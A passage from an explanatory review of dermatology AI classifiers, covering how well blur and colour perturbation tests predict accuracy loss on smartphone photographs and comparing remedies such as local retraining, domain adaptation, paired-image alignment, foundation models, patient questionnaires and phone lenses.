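Perturbation tests probably understate the loss on photographs because altering a dermoscopic image cannot restore surface detail that the dermatoscope suppressed. Suppose two moles look identical through a dermatoscope, but one has a rough surface. Any fixed change to blur or colour would leave their images identical to each other, but ordinary photographs of them would differ because light glints off the rough mole. A program can add a bright patch to the image, as Khan and Ahmad did, but it cannot determine from the image where that particular lesion would shine.

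A dermoscopic image also leaves out most of the skin around the lesion. A tester can shrink the image to imitate camera distance, but has to invent whatever fills the rest of the frame.

These alterations also cannot cleanly remove the structures beneath the skin surface. Enough blur will erase a pigment network, but it also softens the lesion's outline, which a well-focused photograph would show sharply. Broader structures survive, as the 95% figure for a 2.5 mm pattern shows. A classifier that relies on a pigment network may therefore do well under mild blur, which leaves much of the network visible, but fail on photographs that show no network. The tester would need an alteration that removed the network and kept everything else sharp.

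The usual reply is that a bad result can be informative even when a good one is not. If a slight change in brightness flips many of a classifier's decisions on dermoscopic images, differences in exposure between phones will very probably flip some on photographs too, on top of any errors caused by the missing structures. A developer might reasonably reject such a classifier before spending money on a clinical study, but a classifier that passed the test would still need that study.

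Testers can also avoid most of the objection by altering photographs instead of dermoscopic images. A photograph already has the glare, the background and the missing detail, so blurring it imitates a badly focused photograph quite well. This test measures how poor focus or exposure affects a classifier already in use on photographs. It does not measure the loss from switching from a dermatoscope to a smartphone, because that loss is already present in the unaltered photographs.

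A blur test on photographs could also help decide which pictures to refuse. The developer would increase σ until sensitivity fell by more than an acceptable amount, then reject any picture with at least that much blur. Young and colleagues recommend that a classifier first check focus, lighting and artefacts, then ask for a new picture or a human opinion if the image is inadequate. *Automatic Focus Assessment on Dermoscopic Images Acquired with Smartphones* notes that mobile skin apps often neither guide users as they take a picture nor check its quality afterwards.

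A blur check would presumably have passed nearly all of the professional photographs from Heidelberg, so rejecting bad pictures would not have prevented most of the loss there.

### Four meanings of "anticipate"

A developer might want a perturbation test to predict any of four things, and success at one does not guarantee success at another:

| Prediction | What the developer would learn |
|---|---|
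| Ranking of models | Which of several classifiers will lose least on photographs |
| Size of the loss | How many points of AUC or sensitivity a classifier will lose |
| Lesions that will fail | Which lesions it will get right on dermoscopic images and wrong on photographs |
| Direction of error | Whether it will miss more cancers or raise more false alarms |

The best evidence on ranking comes from everyday photographs of animals and objects. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost on computer-altered images and on several collections of unaltered images. For two established sets of alterations, these losses had correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with losses on photographs gathered in the same way as the originals, but only 0.57 and 0.44 with losses on artistic renderings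 of the same objects. Going from dermoscopic images to smartphone photographs also changes the kind of picture, so the lower figures are probably the better guide, although results for skin lesions could differ.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that changes in brightness, blur and colour saturation correlated better with real differences between collections of everyday images than some other alterations did. Laugros and colleagues found that tests with more categories of alteration were better predictors, so a skin test that has only blur and brightness might predict better if it also included colour casts and changes of scale.

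The skin evidence gives little reason to think that blur and colour tests can predict the size of the loss. The AUC hardly changed when Maron and colleagues tested images with a single alteration, but it fell by 0.086 when Vollmer and colleagues replaced dermoscopic images with photographs. Stronger alterations would produce a larger drop, but with 15 alterations at five strengths, a tester who already knew the size of the loss could nearly always find a combination that matched it.

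There is less evidence for individual lesions. Young and colleagues found that the same lesion often flipped under several different alterations, so instability is partly a property of the lesion and might carry over to photographs. Their main results do not show how many of the 16 lesions that flipped under alteration were also among the 24 that flipped between real pictures. If the two kinds of flip were unrelated, about four lesions would be in both groups by chance.

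The usual measures cannot predict the direction of error. A flip rate counts missed cancers and new false alarms together, and an average absolute change in score does not distinguish rises from falls. To anticipate the fall in scores on the Heidelberg photographs, a tester would have to record whether each score went up or down.

### A test on paired images

Paired images would let researchers check all four predictions at once, but no published study of skin lesions appears to have used them this way. Maron and colleagues came closest by comparing altered and repeated dermoscopic images, though their study included no photographs.

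The researchers would need a paired collection such as MILK10k and about 20 classifiers trained only on dermoscopic images of other lesions. The classifiers should differ in design and training. A group like the 20 dermoscopic networks that Rios-Duarte and colleagues trained would be suitable. The researchers would fix each classifier's threshold on separate dermoscopic images and choose the alterations and their strengths before looking at any photographs. Each classifier would then score the original dermoscopic images, the altered versions and the photographs. Cropping the photographs around the lesion would keep differences in how large it appears from dominating the results, and a second run without cropping would show how much those differences matter.

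To check the ranking, the researchers would order the classifiers by the AUC they lost on altered images and again by the AUC they lost on photographs. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of classifiers and d is the difference between a classifier's two ranks. The value is 1 if the orders match perfectly, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In this invented example with six classifiers, rank 1 is the smallest loss:

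| Classifier | AUC lost on altered images | AUC lost on photographs | Ranks | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.11 | 3 and 5 | 4 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.08 | 4 and 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5 and 4 | 1 |
| F | 0.09 | 0.13 | 6 and 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Six classifiers in random order would agree or disagree at least this strongly about one time in ten, so the apparent agreement could be due to chance. With 20 classifiers, even a correlation of about 0.45 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers should also check whether ranking the classifiers by their ordinary accuracy on unaltered images works just as well. It would have worked just as well in the comparison by Khan and Ahmad, where both orders were identical.

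The same invented figures show why a good ranking does not predict the size of each loss. The six classifiers lose an average of 0.042 on altered images and 0.085 on photographs. Doubling each loss on altered images would make the averages nearly equal, but it would predict a loss of 0.02 for classifier A, which loses 0.06, and 0.18 for classifier F, which loses 0.13. A fair check would calculate the correction from half of the classifiers and measure its errors on the other half.

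If blur and colour tests anticipate failures on individual lesions, the lesions whose classification changes when the image is altered should be the ones the classifier gets wrong on photographs. In the Heidelberg test, Moleanalyzer pro classified 279 lesions correctly on dermoscopic images but got 76 of them (27%) wrong on photographs. Suppose a blur and colour test had flagged 40 of the 279 as unstable, and 20 of those were among the 76. Half of the flagged lesions would then have failed, almost twice the overall rate, but the test would have found only about a quarter of the failures. It would also have to predict failures better than a simpler warning sign, a score close to the threshold, which requires no extra computation.

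The classification of some lesions would change between any two pictures, even with the same instrument, and the researchers need to know how many lesions this affects. MILK10k cannot provide this baseline because it has only one dermoscopic image of each lesion. The ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* could provide it, with 117 series of five images taken one after another. It contains only melanocytic (pigment-cell) lesions, so it would not cover basal cell carcinoma.

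For the direction of error, the researchers would calculate the average signed change in score separately for cancers and benign lesions. They would also analyse brightening and darkening separately, since opposite effects could cancel out. Anyone who had read the Heidelberg results could guess that scores fall on photographs, so a more demanding check is whether the test predicts which diagnoses are exceptions, as basal cell carcinoma was in Heidelberg.

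## What reduces the loss?

Lowering the decision threshold costs almost nothing, but in Heidelberg it recovered only a third of the cancers lost by using photographs. The other remedies need more data, more information about the patient or a different device:

| Remedy | What it needs | Can it supply information missing from a photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Train on photographs from the place of use | Local photographs with diagnoses | No |
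| Adapt the classifier without diagnoses | Local photographs only | No |
| Align the two image types during training | Both kinds of image of each lesion, with diagnoses | No |
| Pretrain on a large mixed collection | 100,000 to 2 million images, then some photographs with diagnoses | No |
| Ask about the lesion and the patient | A few answers with each photograph | Yes, but not the structures under the skin |
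| Attach a lens to the phone | A device for every user | Yes, if it suppresses glare |

### Training on local photographs

*DermAI* tests the most direct remedy. Staff at a public university hospital in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco used a phone app to collect 3,401 photographs over two years. The team trained five network designs on the older Brazilian collection, PAD-UFES-20, and combined their answers in two ways. It then repeated the process with other training photographs. The table gives the average accuracy of the seven resulting classifiers on six diagnoses:

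| Training photographs | Tested on PAD-UFES-20 | Tested on DDI | Tested on DermAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 74.6% | 16.7% | 49.8% |
| PAD-UFES-20 without poor images | 78.2% | 15.8% | 52.0% |
| DermAI | 71.8% | 41.5% | 80.4% |
| PAD-UFES-20 without poor images, and DermAI | 85.1% | 57.0% | 85.1% |
| PAD-UFES-20, DermAI and DDI | 79.7% | 77.8% | 79.6% |

Classifiers trained on PAD-UFES-20 lost 25 points on the DermAI photographs, although both collections were taken in Brazil with phones and without a dermatoscope. On DDI, the Stanford photographs, they were right one time in six, the same as guessing among six diagnoses. Combining networks did not help. The two combinations trained on PAD-UFES-20 scored about 53% on the DermAI photographs, while the best single network scored 56%.

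Training on DermAI photographs raised accuracy on that collection by 31 points. The paper's abstract calls this fine-tuning, but its methods describe retraining the same designs on the new images. Adding DDI photographs to the training set raised accuracy on DDI from 57.0% to 77.8%, while accuracy on the other two collections fell by about five points. The paper concludes that this addition did not help, but for a clinic whose patients resembled those in DDI, the gain would outweigh the losses.

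The 80.4% may be too high. *DermAI* reports 200 distinct lesions, but its benign, malignant and precancerous totals add up to 3,401. If 200 is right, each lesion appears in about 17 photographs, and a random split would put pictures of the same lesion in both the training and test sets. The paper does not report keeping each patient's pictures in the same set. Such overlap could not affect the 71.8% that DermAI-trained classifiers scored on PAD-UFES-20, which is close to the 74.6% scored by classifiers trained on that collection.

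The results support fine-tuning on local photographs, which Vollmer and colleagues suggested after the Heidelberg test. But no classifier in the experiment was trained on dermoscopic images, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning would reduce the loss for one that was.

### Checking pictures as people take them

The DermAI app also uses a small network on the phone to screen each picture for blur, wrong exposure and compression damage, and it prompts the user to retake the picture if the quality is too poor. The team trained this network on images that it had digitally degraded. A dermatologist then reviews each accepted picture, marks the lesion's centre and draws a circle around the lesion.

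The only measured benefit comes from using the same check to remove poor images from PAD-UFES-20 before training. This raised average accuracy by 3.6 points on PAD-UFES-20 and 2.2 points on DermAI, but lowered it by 0.9 points on DDI. If the team also removed poor images from the PAD-UFES-20 test set, part of the 3.6 points came from an easier test. These results don't measure the effect of refusing a user's picture.

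As with SkinVision, refusing pictures has a cost that the usual accuracy figures leave out. Suppose an app rejects a share r of the pictures of cancers, a share g of those users never supply an acceptable one, and sensitivity on accepted pictures is S. The app then catches this share of the photographed cancers:

(1 − r · g) · S

If r is 20% and g is 50%, one cancer in ten gets no verdict. A classifier that would have caught 60.5% of cancers without the check must then catch at least 67.2% of those in accepted pictures to find as many. *DermAI* does not report how many pictures the app rejected, so readers cannot make this calculation for that app. The share of cancers that get no verdict is probably small in a clinic, where staff can retake the picture at once, and larger among people trying to photograph their own backs.

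### Adapting without diagnoses

Local photographs are much easier to collect than local diagnoses, which may require biopsies. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses images with known diagnoses from one collection and images without diagnoses from the place of use. In its adversarial form, the network's early layers turn every image into a list of numbers. One classifier predicts the diagnosis from those numbers, and a second predicts which collection the image came from. Training adjusts the early layers to reduce

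L = L(diagnosis) − λ · L(collection)

where each L measures the errors of one classifier and λ sets the balance. The minus sign rewards numbers that make the collection hard to identify. If this succeeds, the numbers no longer reveal which instrument took the picture, and the diagnosis classifier can use them for either kind.

In *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues (2023) compared eight adaptation methods. They started from 4,699 HAM10000 images of melanomas and nevi and adapted a network to ten other sets, which differed in clinic, patient age or body site. Three adversarial methods (BSP, ADDA and DANN) improved the results on all ten.

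Chamarthi and colleagues mainly measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas at each level of sensitivity. Guessing gives a value equal to the share of melanomas in the set. On the largest set, from Barcelona, melanomas made up 41% of the images, and BSP raised the value from 0.57 to 0.75. On melanomas of the head and neck from a New York collection, the best methods only raised it from 0.68 to 0.73. All eleven sets were dermoscopic, and the team left ordinary photographs to future work, so the benchmark did not test a switch from dermatoscope to phone.

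Wang and colleagues did adapt networks across image types. Their six collections, three dermoscopic and three photographic, allow a comparison of DANN with no adaptation in each direction. These are averages of their published AUCs for telling melanoma from nevus:

| Training and test images | Without adaptation | With DANN | Pairs of collections that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic, then photographs | 0.68 | 0.76 | 9 of 9 |
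| Photographs, then dermoscopic | 0.70 | 0.71 | 5 of 9 |
| Photographs, then other photographs | 0.65 | 0.75 | 5 of 6 |

DANN improved every transfer from dermoscopic images to photographs. One of the largest gains was from ISIC 2018 to PAD-UFES-20, where the AUC rose from 0.600 to 0.722. But networks trained on photographs gained even more when adapted to another collection of photographs. The benefit may therefore come more from adjusting to the new clinic, patients and framing than from adjusting to the new instrument. The tiny images and the small number of melanomas in the PAD-UFES-20 test set also limit these results.

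Pooling labelled collections worked about as well as adaptation. Wang and colleagues trained on the other five collections together, showing melanomas and nevi equally often. The average AUC on the three photographic collections was 0.78 without adaptation and 0.81 with DANN. A developer who can obtain labelled photographs from other clinics may gain more from training on them than from adapting a network trained only on dermoscopic images.

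Adversarial adaptation can also fail when the mix of diagnoses differs between collections. ISIC 2018 has about six nevi for every melanoma, while the photographs that Wang and colleagues selected from Fitzpatrick17k include about two melanomas for every nevus. Training may have to make some melanomas in the photographs resemble nevi in ISIC 2018 to make the two collections look alike overall. In tests with eight diagnoses, Wang and colleagues found that errors rose strongly with the difference in mix, and that adding DANN to balanced, pooled training raised average accuracy only from 61.4% to 61.8%.

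### Aligning paired images

Paired images allow a more precise form of alignment, because the network can learn that two different-looking pictures show the same lesion. *MIFR* does this in four steps:

1. One network, or encoder, processes the photograph and another processes the dermoscopic image. Both start from a network trained on everyday pictures.
2. A few further layers convert each encoder's output into 512 numbers, scaled so that the list, treated as an arrow in 512 dimensions, has length 1.
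3. Training shrinks the angle between the two arrows for the same lesion.
4. A shared classifier predicts melanoma, nevus or basal cell carcinoma from either arrow.

For a photograph's arrow z(p) and a dermoscopic image's arrow z(d), the penalty in step 3 is

1 − z(p) · z(d)

The product is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each arrow had two numbers instead of 512, the arrows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a product of 0.96, so the penalty would be 0.04.

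The system could minimize this penalty alone by giving every image the same arrow, which would be useless. *MIFR* therefore adds a second penalty when any of the 512 numbers varies too little between images, and a third, weaker one when different numbers carry the same information. The three penalties together have a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the diagnosis, because the team found that a larger weight suppressed useful differences. Training also draws lesions with the same diagnosis together and removes information about skin tone. After training, the system needs only one picture of either type.

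The team trained on two paired collections, HIBA and Derm7pt, and held back a fifth of the images as an internal test. These are the AUCs:

| Version | Internal test | PAD-UFES-20 photographs | ISIC 2019 dermoscopic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis training only | 0.974 | 0.840 | 0.866 |
| Diagnosis training and alignment | 0.962 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Everything except alignment | 0.975 | Not reported | Not reported |
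| Full system | 0.968 | 0.919 | 0.805 |
| PatchAlign, an earlier method | 0.979 | 0.887 | 0.863 |

The full system's other training goals could explain both its gain on the outside photographs and the loss on dermoscopic images. Alignment slightly lowered the AUC in the two internal comparisons where it was the only difference. It might still help on unfamiliar photographs, which is its purpose, but the team would have to run the second and third versions on PAD-UFES-20 to find out.

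PatchAlign's results are another reason for caution. It matches parts of an image to written descriptions of the disease and does not align photographs with dermoscopic images. It still achieved more than half of the full system's gain on PAD-UFES-20 and lost almost no performance on ISIC 2019. A clinic that uses both kinds of image could avoid the loss on dermoscopic images by keeping its existing classifier for them and using the aligned one only for photographs.

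### Training at scale on several image types

Developers first train a foundation model on a huge collection of images without diagnoses, then adapt it to particular tasks. In *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2024) built one called PanDerm from 2.1 million images. About 460,000 were clinical photographs, 384,000 were dermoscopic images, and the rest were microscope images of tissue and crops from whole-body photographs. The team hid half of each image and trained the network to predict how another network, already trained on everyday pictures and captions, would represent the hidden parts.

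PanDerm outperformed three other pretrained networks on ordinary photographs. Its AUC on PAD-UFES-20 was 0.935, compared with 0.887 for the next best network. On the Derm7pt photographs, its AUC was 0.876, compared with 0.797 for the next best.

These tests show that pretraining can reduce the number of labelled photographs needed. With a tenth of the PAD-UFES-20 training labels, PanDerm reached an AUC of 0.877, about the same as a network pretrained on everyday pictures reached with all of them (0.878). With the smallest share of labels for the Derm7pt photographs (5%), however, PanDerm had a lower AUC (0.674) than DINOv2, a general-purpose model (0.713). The tests don't show that pretraining removes the need for labelled photographs, because Yan and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to labelled photographs from each collection before testing on the rest.

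Yan and colleagues also tested PanDerm's melanoma detection on three outside collections that they describe as clinical photographs, and report AUC gains of 2.1% to 4.0% over the other pretrained networks. These gains don't measure how much accuracy PanDerm loses between image types. They also label the PH2 collection as clinical, but its images are dermoscopic. If PH2 was among the three, only two of the tests used photographs.

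A later comparison gives a less favourable picture of PanDerm. Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu (2026), in *ADAPT*, pretrained a network on 113,087 dermoscopic images and 8,099 clinical photographs in about 15 hours on a single graphics processor. They then fine-tuned and tested it separately on each image type in three paired collections, alongside PanDerm and a network that had seen only everyday pictures. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the diagnoses:

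| Collection and image type | Everyday pictures only | PanDerm | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILK10k, dermoscopic | 0.451 | 0.436 | 0.502 |
| MILK10k, photographs | 0.381 | 0.351 | 0.407 |
| Derm7pt, dermoscopic | 0.631 | 0.610 | 0.740 |
| Derm7pt, photographs | 0.528 | 0.513 | 0.543 |
| MIDAS, dermoscopic | 0.729 | 0.725 | 0.754 |
| MIDAS, photographs | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.860 |

PanDerm scored below the network pretrained on everyday pictures in all six tests. Sağlam and colleagues used a smaller version of PanDerm than Yan and colleagues did, and retrained the whole network instead of adding a simple classifier, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other. But pretraining on millions of skin images evidently does not guarantee better results on photographs.

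ADAPT scored higher than the network pretrained only on everyday pictures, by an average of 0.062 on dermoscopic images and 0.012 on photographs. The gain on photographs may be smaller because they made up only 7% of ADAPT's pretraining images, or because they contain less for a better network to find. The MIDAS photographs don't help distinguish between these explanations, because all seven networks in the study scored within 0.011 of each other on them. Sağlam and colleagues did not fine-tune on one image type and test on the other, so the experiment does not measure the loss from switching.

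Foundation models can also take a dermoscopic image and a photograph together. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study in JAMA Dermatology that compared PanDerm with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases. Using dermoscopic images alone, PanDerm chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine 72.2% of the time. A version that also received photographs and patient details was correct 66.3% of the time. The study added the photographs and details together, so the photographs may not have caused the drop. Human readers of MILK10k pairs had benefited from seeing a photograph after the dermoscopic image, which suggests that the second version of PanDerm combined its inputs badly.

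### Asking about the lesion

A patient can report things that a photograph doesn't show, such as whether a spot itches, bleeds or has grown. Zhuo and colleagues' GAMF-Net uses ten such facts: the patient's age, two facts about previous cancers, and seven about the lesion. These adjust the raw scores from the image network described earlier. Without them, the classification depends on the image alone.

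On PAD-UFES-20, the answers raised balanced accuracy from 61.5% to 70.1% and the average AUC from 0.887 to 0.934. Zhuo and colleagues kept each patient's images in a single part of the data, so the network was never tested on a lesion it had been trained on. The seven facts about the lesion were the most useful group and alone raised balanced accuracy to 66.3%. The gain also depended on how the network used the answers, since simply attaching all of them to the image network's output raised balanced accuracy only to 61.7%.

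The gain might be smaller when patients use the system at home. PAD-UFES-20's records come from clinic appointments, where staff could help patients answer and check whether a lesion was raised. GAMF-Net also receives a marker for each missing answer. If clinics kept fuller records for lesions they biopsied, the system could use those markers as clues to the diagnosis, since every cancer in the collection was biopsied. Zhuo and colleagues did not test the system on any other collection.

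### Putting a lens on the phone

An attachment that suppresses glare can capture some of the structures that an ordinary photograph lacks. The clip-on microscope in *The Role in Teledermoscopy of an Inexpensive and Easy-to-Use Smartphone Device* costs about $50 but does not suppress glare by itself, so the team placed a glass laboratory slide and a layer of liquid between the lens and the skin. This made structures under the surface visible, but reflections from the glass left only a few millimetres of each picture usable, and air bubbles often interfered.

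The team trained three networks on 600 dermoscopic images from ISIC and averaged their answers. It then tested them on pictures of 18 melanomas, 39 nevi and 21 seborrhoeic keratoses, taken once with a standard dermatoscope and once with the phone microscope:

| | Accuracy with the dermatoscope | Accuracy with the phone microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Three dermatologists | 92.3% to 94.9% | 87.2% to 92.3% |
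| Best single network | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Three networks averaged | 57.1% | 83.9% |

The averaged networks did far better with the $50 phone microscope than with the dermatoscope, but the dermatologists did slightly worse with it, so its pictures were probably not more informative. The networks' improvement more likely came from the training images, which the team had chosen from ISIC to resemble the microscope's pictures in resolution and size. The dermatoscope's pictures had fewer pixels per millimetre. If so, the experiment is better evidence for matching training images to the device than for using the microscope.

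The numbers are also too small and uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The networks' published sensitivities are consistent with 33 melanoma pictures from the dermatoscope and 29 from the phone, but not with 18 melanomas, so the networks may have received several pictures of some lesions and a different selection from each device. The team also photographed the melanomas in the operating room and the ordinary benign lesions at routine visits, and a network could have used differences between the two settings to tell the lesions apart.

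The DERM tests described earlier provide much stronger support for proper dermatoscopes that attach to a phone. *The Role in Teledermoscopy* also cites a Norwegian pilot study in which dermatologists received pictures taken with an app and a dermoscopy lens. This was estimated to reduce the need for specialist assessment by around 70%, although the dermatologists made the diagnoses, not a classifier.

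A lens makes each picture more informative, but somebody has to buy it, carry it and use it correctly. The Danish family doctors described earlier still took some poor pictures with their iPhone attachment, and the classifiers were less accurate on those. DERM Zero, the newer product from DERM's maker, works without a lens, but its pictures lack the extra detail a lens provides.
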